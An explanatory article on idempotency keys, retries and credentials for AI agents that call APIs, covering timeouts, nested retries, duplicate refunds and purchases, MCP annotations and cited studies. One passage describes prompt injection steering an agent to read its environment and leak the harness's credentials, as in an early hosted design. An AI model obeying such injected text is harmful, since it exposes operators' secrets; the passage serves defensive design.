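# Idempotency keys and credentials when AI agents call APIs

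## How can one agent action reach an API twice?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. Agents act on other systems mostly through APIs, the interfaces that let one program send requests to another. An agent can use an API to charge a card, send an email, open a ticket or publish a new version of a website. Each of these is a side effect, a lasting change in a system outside the agent.

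A credential is a secret or token that a service accepts as proof of who is calling and what they may do. An idempotency key is an identifier that the caller sends with every attempt at one action, so that the service carries out the action at most once. An operation is "idempotent" if it has the same effect whether it runs once or several times. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but turning it up by one degree is not. Programmers relied on both credentials and idempotency keys long before language models existed. Agents make them harder to handle because part of the calling program is now a model that reads text from strangers and whose output varies from run to run.

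### The path of a refund

An AI customer-support agent at an online shop needs to refund a customer 40 dollars because one item in her 120-dollar order arrived broken. The refund is one logical action, meaning that it should happen only once, however many requests it takes.

Her message arrives at the harness, the program that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The harness sends the model the conversation and a list of functions it may use. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request for the harness to run a named function with given arguments. Here the function makes a refund, and the arguments are an order number and the amount 40. The harness runs the function, which builds a web request, attaches the shop's credential and passes the request to a client library. The library sends it over the network to the payment company's API, the downstream API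 in this example. The payment API checks the credential, makes the refund and replies with a confirmation number. The reply passes back through the library, the function and the harness to the model, which then writes a message telling the customer that her money is on its way.

| Stop on the path | Does it hold the credential? | Could it set the idempotency key? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It has no need to | Yes, if the refund function takes a key as an argument |
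| Harness | Often, though separate software can hold it | Yes |
| Refund function | Yes, unless other code adds it later | Yes |
| Client library | Yes, while it sends the request | Yes; some libraries make one up when none is present |
| Payment API | It verifies the credential | No, it compares the keys that arrive |

The refund in this example is partial because a service can make the refund of a whole charge naturally idempotent. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint from Microsoft that tests agents on simulated services, puts its billing service's refund call in that class. But a second request to refund 40 dollars of a 120-dollar charge looks like a valid new refund.

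### Which parts of the path count as trusted code

Trusted code is ordinary software that the operator controls and that the model can't alter or read secrets from. The question of trust doesn't apply to the payment company's servers, because the shop doesn't run them. The refund function and the client library run inside the harness, so they are usually trusted if the harness is. Whether the harness is trusted depends on where it runs.

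Many agents have a shell, a tool that runs whatever commands the model writes. If the shell shares a machine with the harness and the operating system doesn't separate them, a command can print the harness's environment variables, where programs often keep their credentials. It can also open the file where the harness records which refunds it has sent. Even without an attack, a careless clean-up command can delete that file. An attacker can deliberately target the credentials and the file through prompt injection, which is text in material the model reads that steers it to act against its operator's or user's wishes.

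Anthropic first used this arrangement in its hosted service. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an initial design that put the harness, the session log and the code written by Claude, the company's model, into one container, a walled-off environment on a server. The container also held the credentials, so an attacker only had to get Claude to read its own environment to steal them. Anthropic's engineers then moved the harness out of the container and put the tokens for outside services in a vault. A proxy now fetches the tokens and calls the services, and even the harness never receives them.

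OpenAI gives developers similar advice. Its *Sandbox Agents* separates the harness from the sandbox, the environment where model-directed commands run, though it notes that putting the harness inside the sandbox is convenient for prototypes. In OpenAI's *Migrate a Legacy Codebase with Sandbox Agents*, a "trusted host process" outside the sandbox owns the harness, the credentials and the audit record. On another developer page, OpenAI warns that agent-generated code can read the key that developers place in its environment, and it restricts that key to connecting environments. Both vendors are describing their own products, and the only figures Anthropic gives for its change concern how quickly sessions begin to respond. The security point hardly needs measuring, since it follows from what a shell can do. However, shared hardware is harmless in itself, and a harness in a separate container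 or under a separate user account can still be trusted code, as long as the model's commands cannot cross that boundary.

### Why a timeout is not a failure

If a client library gets no reply within a set period, say 30 seconds, it stops waiting and reports a timeout to the refund function. The timeout shows only that no reply came in that time, though it is natural to read it as a failed refund.

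There are several possible explanations when a refund request gets no confirmation. The request may have been lost on the way, in which case no money moved. The payment API may have made the refund, but the connection broke before the confirmation got back. Or the request may still be in a queue at the payment company and take effect a minute later, after the caller has stopped waiting, which is called a late commit. The payment company Stripe warns customers in *Advanced error handling* that getting the connection back does not reveal whether the original request succeeded.

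Li formalizes the idea. Let *s* be the hidden outcome of a request and *o* the response the agent receives. Two outcomes *s* and *s′* are observation-equivalent for *o* if P(*o* | *s*) = P(*o* | *s′*) and if every query the agent makes before the effect becomes visible returns the same answer under both. For a timeout, the outcomes "never executed", "executed, reply lost" and "still in flight" are observation-equivalent. In Li's simulation, the probabilities are equal by construction. On a real network, one outcome may be more likely than another, but a caller that has seen only a single timeout still cannot rule any of them out.

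Therefore, no fixed response to the timeout alone can be right every time. Always resending the request fixes the case where it was lost, but pays the customer twice if only the reply was lost. Never resending avoids the double payment, but leaves the customer unpaid if the request was lost.

Li also checked that the agents in the study couldn't tell whether a timed-out write had taken effect. Li ran them through pairs of simulated worlds that differed only in whether it had, and the agent's first action after the timeout matched in 87% of pairs. Two runs of the same world matched 82% of the time, so the variation came from the model's own randomness and not from a clue in the response.

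An ambiguous outcome is a timeout or error after which the caller cannot tell whether the side effect happened. Timeouts are the most common kind, but an HTTP 500 (internal server error) is also ambiguous because the server can return it before or after doing the work. In Li's simulated services, however, a 429 ("too many requests") always means that the service rejected the request without executing it, so the caller can retry later without risking a duplicate.

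### Where the repeats come from

The lowest layer that can repeat a request is the client library. Stripe's Python library has a setting for automatic retries, and its documentation shows it set to two, which allows three attempts in all. A connection error or a timeout can trigger a retry. The risk of a duplicate write is small with this library because it generates an idempotency key when the programmer hasn't supplied one. But many services don't accept idempotency keys, and a library that retries calls to one of them will send the write again without reporting the first error to the model.

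One level up, the harness may retry the whole tool call. LangChain, which makes a widely used toolkit for building agents, offers a component that does this automatically. By default, it retries up to twice after the initial call, waiting one second before the first retry and two before the second. Each retry runs the refund function from the start, so the client library treats it as a new request and begins a new series of attempts. If the library generates its own idempotency keys, the new series gets a new key.

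A crash can also cause repeated calls. Long tasks often run on a workflow engine, such as Temporal, which saves progress step by step so that a restarted process can resume where the old one stopped. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes these engines as logging a workflow's history, re-executing it from the log after a failure, and completing each step exactly once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes workflow execution as "at least once". Both descriptions can be true because the engine can record a result exactly once, but it cannot update its log at the same instant as the outside world changes. If the process dies after the payment API has made a refund but before the engine has recorded it, the step is still unfinished in the log, so the engine runs it again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* mentions a retry that requested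 a code merge a second time, after which the workflow reported success and alerted nobody.

The same gap exists whenever a harness recovers from a log. When a harness fails in Anthropic's service, a new one reads the session log and resumes from the last event. If a refund request went out just before the crash and its result never reached the log, the new harness would have a tool call with no result.

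The model itself can make the same tool call again. If a container dies in the middle of a command, Anthropic's harness reports a tool-call error to Claude, which may retry. The container could have died before or after the side effect, so the retry may repeat it. A model can also repeat an action that succeeded, because harnesses trim long conversations to save space, and old tool results are among the first things removed. If the refund's confirmation number was trimmed, nothing left in the model's context shows that the refund took place.

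*Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) describes a duplicate purchase by an agent that Yin's company runs to manage cryptocurrency wallets. On 30 April 2026, a scheduled agent was to make its daily purchase of bitcoin with 200 USDT, a token pegged to the dollar. The component that executes transactions reported "failed", so the agent tried again. Both purchases went through, as two Ethereum transactions three minutes apart, and 400 USDT left the wallet instead of 200. The developers had already patched the executing component after an earlier near-miss, but the patch did not prevent the duplicate because the scheduling agent above it still treated the first "failed" as final.

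The account deserves some caution because it comes from a single-author preprint about Yin's own product. Outsiders cannot check it, since Yin withholds the transaction records to protect the wallet owner's privacy. Yin also reports 87 runs of the scheduled purchase over the system's lifetime with no duplicates, which fits the April incident only if the count began after it. Still, the mechanism is the same simple one as in the refund example, with a misleading error instead of a timeout, and Yin had little to gain by inventing an embarrassing loss.

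### How nested retries multiply

Retries by the client library, the harness and the model are nested, so their attempts multiply. If the library makes up to *a* attempts each time the function runs, the harness runs the function up to *b* times per tool call, and the model makes the tool call up to *c* times, one logical action can produce up to *a* × *b* × *c* requests. With the values above (three attempts in Stripe's example and three by LangChain's default) and a model that tries three times, one refund can produce up to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. Settings usually count retries, not attempts, so the total is easy to underestimate. Three retries mean four attempts, and three layers with four attempts each can produce up to 64 requests.

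The number of attempts reaches the ceiling only if every attempt ends in an error that makes the next layer up retry. Such runs are more common than they would be if errors were independent, because one problem can make many attempts fail. An overloaded payment API that needs 40 seconds for a refund will miss a 30-second limit on most attempts, while still carrying out every request it receives. On a 120-dollar order, no money would be left to refund after the third refund. No single layer records all the attempts. The library's record for any one run of the function shows only three, which looks normal when an API is overloaded.

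### Repeats without a retry

Some duplicates occur without a retry. An agent may split a large task among subagents, which are other agents it starts to work on parts of the task in parallel. Suppose one subagent answers the customer's email while another works through a list of open complaints. Both find the broken item and issue a refund for it. Neither has seen an error, and each request is correct on its own.

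Two copies of one agent can collide in the same way. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a preprint on how agent frameworks pause and restart work, describes a test in which two processes received a person's approval for the same paused run at the same moment. The approved step ran twice in 10 of 10 repetitions on a developer's machine and in 3 of 3 in a container. Neither process reported an error, and the framework's saved state showed a single execution; only a separate record of outside effects revealed the second. In the shop, a manager would click "approve" once and the customer would receive 80 dollars, but the agent's own history would show only one payment. The experiment forced the two processes to start together, so it shows that the race can happen but not how often it would in ordinary use. Separate runs that shared one database did not interfere with each other, and a crash while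 a run waited for approval did no damage.

The last source is redelivery, in which the network or a message queue delivers one request twice without the caller's knowledge. Many queues guarantee at-least-once delivery, so they resend a message if its acknowledgement is lost. In Li's version of this fault, the service receives and executes the request twice, but the agent sees one ordinary success, so no error prompts the agent or any code around it to check again.

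A message can also be redelivered before the agent starts. Yin's second case began with a webhook, a web request by which one service notifies another of an event. On 1 May 2026 an outside service sent a webhook to the wallet system, which accepted it and started to rebalance a portfolio. But a proxy at the edge of the system answered with a 502, the code for a bad reply from the server behind it. As is normal after a 502, the sender delivered the identical message again, eight seconds later. Yin explains that the duplicate would either have started a second run or have met an error that kept the sender from learning of the first, but does not claim that a second rebalancing took place. A second run would have made its own tool calls, and the services downstream would have received what looked like two separate decisions to trade. The developers added a check for repeated messages the same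 day.

Yin's analysis traces duplicates to a false report about what happened, a model that calls again on its own, or the channel that carries the request. Fixing one of these causes does not fix the other two. For example, a retry rule in the client library would not have helped with that webhook, and the doubled swap would still have happened with a filter for repeated webhooks.

Outside Yin's system, the documented cases are mostly bug reports. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects complaints about tool calls from users of 12 agent frameworks and coding assistants. Ten of the 12 entries describe something that ran more than once: a group of agents that ran twice and sent its emails again, a tool that ran a second time after the user had approved it, parallel agents that repeated their commits to a code repository, and retries that charged a card repeatedly. The other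 two concern actions that a rewind failed to undo or undid for the wrong agent. Some of the ten are weaker evidence than the paper's table suggests. The complaint cited for LiveKit, a framework for voice agents, is about duplicate requests to the language model and doubled costs, which need not change anything in an outside system. The collection shows that repeats occur across many independently built frameworks, but not what share of all tool calls are repeats.

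## How does an idempotency key make a repeated request harmless?

Many requests need no key, because running them again changes nothing. If an agent sets a support ticket's status to "closed" five times, the result is the same as setting it once. But each successful request to create a charge adds another charge to the customer's card. The HTTP standard makes this distinction by method, the verb that opens each web request. It defines GET, PUT and DELETE as idempotent, but not POST, which most APIs use to create things, or PATCH, which edits part of a record.

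A naturally idempotent operation is safe to repeat only if nothing else changes the same data in between. Suppose a request to close a ticket gets stuck in a queue, the agent sends it again, and the customer reopens the ticket an hour later. If the queued copy then arrives, it closes the ticket again, against the customer's wishes. A service that tracked requests by key could recognise the late copy and leave the ticket open, so a key can be worth having even on an operation that looks safe.

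*Making retries safe with idempotent APIs* (Featonby, 2021) explains why Amazon Web Services (AWS) prefers to have the caller attach an identifier to each request instead of comparing the request with recent ones to spot repeats. Only the caller can tell whether an identical request is a repeat. Two identical requests to create a database table, seconds apart, are probably one request sent twice, but two identical requests to start a server may come from a customer who wants two servers. A shop has the same problem with two 40-dollar refunds on one order, which could be a repeat or could be for two broken mugs.

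### What the service stores and does

For each key, the service keeps a small record.

| Field | In the refund example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup key | The shop's account plus the idempotency key | Finds an earlier attempt |
| Fingerprint | A hash of the order number and the amount, 40 | Catches a key reused for a different request |
| State | "In progress" or "complete" | Separates a running attempt from a finished one |
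| Response | Status code and body, with the confirmation number | Lets the service replay its answer |
| Expiry time | For example, 24 hours after the first attempt | Marks when the service may delete the record |

The steps below simplify what the service does with that record. The error codes come from *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft standard written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

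```
handle(account, key, request):
    if key is missing:       return error 400
    if request is invalid:   return an error, store nothing
    fp = hash(request.parameters)

    claimed = insert_if_absent(account, key, fp,
                               state = "in progress",
                               expires = now + retention)
    if not claimed:
        record = read(account, key)
        if record.fingerprint != fp:       return error 422
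        if record.state == "in progress":  return error 409
        return record.response             # replay, no new effect

    response = execute(request)
    save(account, key, state = "complete", response)
    return response
```

For security, the lookup key includes the account. Jena and Dalal point out that without it, an attacker who guessed another client's key could fetch that client's stored response. Including the account also makes a retry under a different account look like a new request.

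### Two attempts at once

The `insert_if_absent` line prevents most duplicates. It looks up the key and claims it in one indivisible step. Suppose two processes resume the same approved refund at the same moment and send it with the same key. If the service looked up the key and then claimed it in a separate step, both lookups could find nothing, and both refunds would go ahead. A database with a uniqueness rule on the lookup key accepts one insert and rejects the other, however close together they arrive.

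The losing attempt gets a 409, the HTTP code for a conflict. The same thing happens when a service is slow. If a refund takes 40 seconds and the client library gives up after 30, a retry at 31 seconds gets a 409 because the record is still marked "in progress". By 45 seconds the record is marked "complete", so a retry gets the original confirmation number. The caller only has to wait and retry with the same key. Stripe warns that switching to a new key after a 409 can start a second operation, and a model that interprets "conflict" as "failed" could easily make that mistake if it controls the key.

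### The same key with a different request

Suppose the first attempt asked for a 40-dollar refund, and the agent reuses the key in a request for 45. Executing the new request would break the rule of one effect per key. Replaying the stored answer would be worse in a way, because the caller would take the confirmation of 40 dollars as confirmation of 45. The service therefore rejects the request, and Jena and Dalal recommend a 422 error. Featonby writes that AWS considers it safest to assume the customer wanted a different outcome. AWS's DynamoDB database rejects such requests with an *IdempotentParameterMismatchException*.

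Jena and Dalal let each service decide whether to fingerprint the whole request or only selected fields. The choice matters more with agents than with ordinary programs. If the refund function takes a free-text reason, a model may write "item arrived broken" the first time and "damaged on arrival" the second. A fingerprint of the whole request would reject the second attempt as a different refund, while one of only the order and the amount would accept it as a repeat. The rejection is the safer mistake, as long as the agent doesn't respond by taking a new key. Stripe tells callers to confirm that the original operation neither succeeded nor is still running before they change the parameters.

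### A crash between the effect and the stored result

If the process in the steps above dies between `execute` and `save`, the money has moved but the record is still marked "in progress". Every retry gets a 409 until the record expires, and the first retry after that pays the customer again. Clearing old "in progress" records sooner only makes the second payment happen earlier.

Featonby's remedy is to record the key and make all the changes in one ACID operation, which in a database means a transaction whose changes take effect together or not at all. If `execute` and `save` run in one transaction, a crash leaves either both the refund and the stored response or neither. A retry gets the stored response if it exists. Otherwise, the service can clear the abandoned claim and run the request again, provided it also prevents a slow process from finishing its transaction after losing its claim.

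This works when the whole effect is inside the service's own database. *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres*, a programmer's guide to building such a service, treats this as the easier case. A refund is harder because the payment company has to instruct a bank or card network, and a transaction in the company's database can't include changes to theirs. If the company crashes after sending the instruction, it doesn't know whether the refund went through, like the shop after a timeout. It needs a key that the bank accepts, or it has to compare its records with the bank's later.

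Stripe tells callers to treat the outcome of a 500 error as indeterminate. After an incident, Stripe tries to reconcile failed operations, but doesn't guarantee that it will resolve all of them. The stored 500 response doesn't change, even if Stripe later finds that the operation succeeded.

### What real services promise

Jena and Dalal's draft is the closest thing to a common rule, but it isn't a finished standard. Version 07, dated 15 October 2025, expired on 18 April 2026, and no later version appears to have replaced it. Stripe has separate rules for its two API versions. *Idempotent requests* mainly covers API v1, which includes most of Stripe's existing endpoints, and *API v2 overview* covers the newer ones.

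| Contract | Errors | Failures it stores | How long keys last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jena and Dalal's draft | 400 for a missing key, 409 while the first attempt runs, 422 for a changed request | Any completed result, including errors | Each service decides and should publish its policy |
| Stripe, API v1 | 409 while the first attempt runs; an error for changed parameters | Any error after execution begins, including a 500 | At least 24 hours |
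| Stripe, API v2 | An error if a repeat can no longer succeed | None as a final answer; a retry runs the failed work again | 30 days |
| Featonby's account of AWS | A validation error for changed parameters | None that a retry could overcome | For a rented server, its lifetime plus an interval |

These contracts differ most on failures. Stripe's API v1 stores nothing when it rejects a request for an invalid parameter, a bad credential or a rate limit, so the caller can fix the problem and retry with the same key. Once execution has begun, it stores the result, even an error, so a caller that got a 500 will get the same 500 from every retry until the key expires. That prevents a duplicate but may leave the refund undone. API v2 reruns failed or partly failed work and returns an updated response. This completes more actions, but the service must track how far the first attempt got. Powertools,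 an AWS library for building such services, also lets a retry finish the work. It deletes the record of a failed run, so the retry starts from the beginning. This is safe only if the failed run had no side effects.

They also differ in what a repeat returns. Under Stripe's v1 rules, a repeat returns the saved status code and body, with a header that marks the response as a replay. Featonby asks only that the response to a repeat have the same meaning as the first success. In his example, a customer starts a server and gets the state "pending". The same request a few minutes later returns the same server, now "running". If the customer has since shut the server down, a late retry returns it as "terminated" and starts nothing new. AWS's advice isn't entirely consistent, though. *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* describes an identical response even when the system's state has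 changed. A replayed "pending" describes the server at the time of the first attempt, so an agent should check the server's current state before acting on it.

These rules don't help with a service that doesn't support keys. Jena and Dalal note that a client can send the header to any API but can't assume it will have an effect unless it knows the service. They list Stripe, Adyen and Worldpay among the companies that use `Idempotency-Key`, while PayPal uses `PayPal-Request-Id` as its header and Square puts the key in the request body. If an agent's tools add the wrong header, the service may ignore it, and requests will appear to work normally until the first duplicate.

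### When an agent resumes after its key has expired

A retention period of 24 hours is more than enough for an ordinary program, which retries within seconds or minutes, but an agent that waits for a person can easily take longer.

Suppose the support agent sends the 40-dollar refund with a key at 10:00 on Monday and the request times out. The shop requires a manager to approve any second attempt at a payment, so the harness saves the run and asks for approval. The manager is away and approves at 9:00 on Wednesday. The harness loads the saved run and sends an identical request, including the key, 47 hours after the first attempt.

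If the payment company follows Stripe's v1 rules, it has been allowed to delete that key since Tuesday morning. If it has done so and Monday's refund went through, the service finds no record of the key, treats the request as new and pays another 40 dollars. The harness receives a success response without the header that marks a replay, just as it would after a legitimate first refund. Tests are unlikely to reveal the fault, because testers usually approve a paused run within minutes.

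Using a new key on Wednesday would be no better, since it would certainly duplicate Monday's refund if the first request had gone through. Stripe tells callers to use neither the old key nor a new one after the 24 hours. Instead, they should look up the refund, inspect the request in Stripe's dashboard and check the notifications Stripe has sent. If they still can't tell whether the refund went through, they should contact support before repeating the operation.

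The harness can apply this rule with simple arithmetic. Let *t*₀ be the time of the first attempt, *R* the retention period and *d* the longest time a request can spend on the way. A repeat sent at time *t* is covered by the key if

*t* + *d* < *t*₀ + *R*.

With *R* at 24 hours and *d* at five minutes, the harness must send its last repeat before 9:55 on Tuesday. Under API v2's 30 days, Wednesday's repeat would have been in time. The check depends on a record of *t*₀ that survives the pause. Key expiry is also a reason to ask for approval before the first attempt where possible. A refund can then wait a month for approval without an expiry problem, because the service hasn't yet received the key.

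### The proof that keys suffice

Li proves that a caller with a good key doesn't need to know what happened to its first attempt. The proposition covers five possibilities: the request never ran, it ran but the caller doesn't know, it will run late, it ran in part, or it arrived twice. It assumes that the service

1. executes each key at most once,
2. returns the original outcome to repeats, and
3. continues an interrupted batch under the same key from where it stopped.

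Under those conditions, if a caller keeps sending the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement, the side effect happens exactly once, whichever of the five possibilities is true.

To prove it, let *n* be the number of times the side effect happens. Every copy of the request carries the same key, including a late original and any copy the network delivers twice, so *n* ≤ 1 by the first condition. The caller stops only when it receives an acknowledgement, and the service sends one only after the effect has happened, so *n* ≥ 1. Therefore *n* = 1. In a batch, the same argument applies to each item, because the third condition means the service neither repeats the finished items nor skips the rest.

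This is useful when the original request arrives late. For example, a refund request may get stuck in a queue, so the caller sends another copy, which the service executes first. When the original arrives, the service finds a completed record for its key and doesn't issue a second refund. The caller never finds out which copy moved the money, but this doesn't matter because the refund happens only once.

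Li's one-sentence proof is logically sound, but it depends heavily on conditions, some of which it leaves unstated. The first attempt must already carry the key, because if the network delivers a request without one twice, the service executes it twice before any retry begins. The key must also stay the same on every attempt. In Li's simulation, once every write accepted a key, all the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key on a retry.

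The record must outlast every copy of the request, and the paused refund broke this condition. Every copy must also reach the same set of records. Cash App, a payment service, stores keys separately for each region and warns that a payment sent to one region and retried in another produces two payments. Like the expiry problem, this can happen even when the caller handles the key correctly.

The half of the proof that guarantees at least one effect assumes that the service eventually succeeds. A permanent outage breaks that condition, and so can Stripe's v1 practice of storing a 500 error. If a refund failed this way, repeating the request returns only the stored error. The key still prevents a duplicate payment, but the customer doesn't get her money until someone investigates. API v2 comes closer to meeting the condition because it tries the failed work again.

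Two different actions must not share a key. If the customer is owed a second 40-dollar refund and the agent sends it with the first refund's key, the service returns the first refund's confirmation again and pays nothing. The agent then reports a refund that was never made, which may be harder to notice than a double payment. Preventing this depends on how the caller creates its keys.

### What MCP's idempotentHint means

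Many harnesses reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools. A separate program, the MCP server, offers the tools and often calls the downstream API. The server can attach annotations to each tool, including one called `idempotentHint`. Phantom, a software library for MCP, defines a true value as meaning that repeated calls with the same arguments have no additional effect. The annotation only matters for tools that change something.

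A March 2026 blog post about annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives "Safe to retry on failure" as an example of what a client might conclude from a true value. The default is false, so a client should assume that a tool without annotations is unsafe to repeat. According to the post, many servers ship without annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they follow the cautious defaults.

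A true value is only a claim by whoever wrote the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The blog post contrasts hints, which inform a decision, with contracts, which enforce one, and advises developers to keep safety guarantees in deterministic controls. An honest server author can also be wrong, for example after testing two calls in quick succession but never a late repeat.

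Even a correct `idempotentHint` omits most of the information needed to retry safely. A tool that creates charges could take an idempotency key as an argument and correctly set the hint to true, since repeating a call with the same key and amount would not add a second charge. But the hint can't specify which argument is the key, when the key expires, or what happens if the model repeats the call with a reworded description. A harness that relies only on the hint when retrying could therefore still produce the duplicate from the Wednesday example.

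The protocol has no standard place for a key either. In March 2026 the developer MarlzRana (2026) proposed adding an `idempotencyKey` field to tool calls in one of MCP's official software development kits. A maintainer closed the proposal the same day because the field didn't exist in the specification. The maintainers had earlier left idempotency keys for a separate proposal, which nobody had yet filed. The next version of the specification came out on 28 July 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no idempotency key among the additions.

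Every MCP request carries an identifier, but it can't serve as the idempotency key, which must stay the same when the client repeats a request. The July version removed a feature that let a client resume a broken response stream and receive messages it had missed. If the stream breaks now, the client loses the request in progress and must send it again with a new identifier. More generally, Akuma (2026) writes in *Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 servers on AWS* that the new version does not make side effects safe to retry.

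Developers can work around the missing field. A server can define the key as an ordinary tool argument, but then the model may end up writing it. Alternatively, client and server can agree on a private field in the request's metadata, but other companies' software won't recognise it. Either way, the server has to store its keys where all its copies can reach them. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announces the July version, describes being able to send any request to any copy of a server without shared storage as an advantage. That holds for the protocol itself, but if each copy kept idempotency keys only in its own memory, a retry that reached a different copy would look like a new request.

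## Can a careful model avoid duplicates by checking before it retries?

Li modelled six simulated business services on common industry practice, and only two of their eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accept an idempotency key. Li suspects that many real APIs support keys even less. When a write without a key times out, the agent has to find out some other way whether it took effect.

If the 40-dollar refund seemed to fail, a human support worker would open the order and send the refund again only if it wasn't there. A language model can do the same with a read-back, a query made after a write to check whether the write took effect. If the order already shows the refund, the model skips the retry. If the order is confusing, the model can ask a manager.

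Checking before a retry needs only an ordinary query to the payment company. The model can also make judgements that are hard to program in advance, such as recognising that two differently worded posts announce the same product release, or that only half of a batch went through. If better models check more reliably, duplicates might become less common without anyone redesigning an API.

Checking works very well when the write has gone through and only the reply is lost. In that situation, the six strongest models in Li's study repeated the write in only 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked first.

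### Putting the check into code

Weaker models often forget to look. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, therefore put the check into a wrapper, a layer of code around each tool. Their preprint calls the method verify-before-retry:

1. Send the request, with an idempotency key in case the service accepts one.
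2. If the response is a clear success or a clear failure, return it.
3. If it is ambiguous, pause, then run a verifier, a read-only query that returns "true", "false" or "unknown".
4. On "true", report success and send nothing more. On "unknown", check again if the retry limit allows. On "false", send the request again with the same key.
5. When the retry limit runs out, report failure.

The verifier has to test the whole intended result. If it only checked that an invoice row existed, it would accept a half-written row with no amount. A programmer has to write a verifier for each action, because the API call alone doesn't show what counts as done.

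The experiment allowed one retry. With that limit, the published steps, read literally, return "failure" right after sending the second request, without reading its reply. The experiment's code may behave differently. But a wrapper that followed the steps literally could repeat the error behind Yin's duplicate bitcoin purchase, in which one layer wrongly reported "failed" and the layer above it bought again.

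Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compared the wrapper with an agent that retried immediately, in 300 simulated runs of Google's small Gemini Flash-Lite model. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The other was to record an invoice. The chance of a timeout was 5% at the low fault level and 35% at the high one, and the simulator also injected delayed reads, partial writes and conflicts. Each percentage below comes from 25 runs.

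| Task | Fault level | Duplicates when retrying at once | Duplicates with the wrapper | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 0.050 |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 0.062 |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 0.004 |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 0.016 |
| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

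At the high fault level, the wrapper also raised task success from 64% to 100% for customer activation. Success on the invoice task was already at least 96% without it.

The direction of these results is convincing, but their size is harder to interpret. The *p*-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Two of the six are slightly above the usual limit of 0.05, although the paper's summary calls the reduction significant in every setting. More importantly, the baseline's prompt told the model to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, so the experiment doesn't show how much the wrapper adds to a model that is free to check on its own. The wrapper also sent keys, so checking may not explain the whole reduction.

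A separate test on the customer task was meant to show which part of the wrapper mattered. Retrying at once gave about 58% task success and 42% duplicates. The full wrapper gave 72% and 28%. A version that checked but never retried, and reported failure if it couldn't confirm the action, gave 80% and 20%. The gap between the last two is probably too small to show that never retrying is better, but retries didn't improve the results in this test. Each retry was another chance for a fault, and a retry after a stale read could duplicate an action that had already worked.

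### When the original request is still on its way

A check can mislead if it reads stale data. A late commit is worse because there is nothing to find yet when the check runs. Suppose the payment company's queue delays the shop's refund request by 90 seconds, the delay Li used. The other times in this example are illustrative.

| Time | What the agent does | Refunds made so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Sends the 40-dollar refund, which gets stuck in a queue | 0 |
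| 30 s | Receives a timeout | 0 |
| 32 s | Lists the order's refunds and finds none | 0 |
| 35 s | Sends the refund again | 0 |
| 36 s | Receives a confirmation | 1 |
| 40 s | Lists the refunds again and finds exactly one | 1 |
| 90 s | Has already told the customer and finished | 2 |

The agent checked before and after the retry and got accurate answers both times, but the customer still received 80 dollars. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly the same thing in one of Li's runs. Its LinkedIn post timed out, so it listed the recent posts, published again and listed them once more. It then opened a ticket, sent an email and reported the task complete. The original post appeared at 90 seconds.

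Li proves that even careful checking cannot remove this problem. Suppose a write that is not idempotent and has no key times out at time *t*₀. The request may never execute, or it may execute at *t*₀ + δ. Let λ be the lag before a completed write shows up in queries. Now consider any agent that acts only on what it observes and is certain to complete the task within time *T* of the timeout if the request never executes. Li claims that this agent is certain to create a duplicate if the request does execute and δ > *T* + λ.

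The proof has four steps:

1. In the world where the request never executes, only a resend can complete the task. The agent therefore resends at some time *t*ᵣ, no later than *t*₀ + *T*.
2. In the world where the request is late, no query can reveal it before *t*₀ + δ + λ, which is after *t*ᵣ.
3. Up to *t*ᵣ, the agent has therefore seen exactly the same things in both worlds, so it resends in both.
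4. In the late world, the original then executes as well, which makes two.

For example, if the agent always settles the matter within 10 minutes and queries lag by 2, a request that is stuck for 13 minutes will cause a duplicate. A more patient agent has a larger *T*, but a longer delay will catch it too. (The argument in fact works for any δ longer than *T*, so the added λ isn't strictly needed.)

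The proof doesn't cover an agent that never resends and so leaves lost refunds unpaid. It also assumes that queries return the same answer in both worlds until the late write becomes visible. A payment company could break that assumption by offering a status query that distinguishes "still pending" from "ended without effect", and so could a human with access to the company's internal records. An idempotency key avoids the dilemma because the original request does nothing if it arrives after the retry.

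*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), another preprint, turns this into a rule for a single decision. A retry is justified only if a valid key protects it, or if the evidence shows that the earlier request has not taken effect and will not do so later. An empty read-back meets neither condition, because it fits three situations. The numbers below are how many times the side effect happens in each.

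| After an empty read-back, the agent... | Request never ran | Request still in flight | Request done but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resends without a key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Resends with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does nothing more | 0 | 1 | 1 |

By this rule, an agent that resends without a key and happens to get the right result was lucky.

### How often models get it wrong

Li built a test environment called LIMBO to measure how models behave in these situations. Its six simulated services handle social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployments. Tasks come from twelve templates. One has the model announce a release on two platforms, then open a ticket and email a summary. Every instruction ends by asking that each action happen exactly once.

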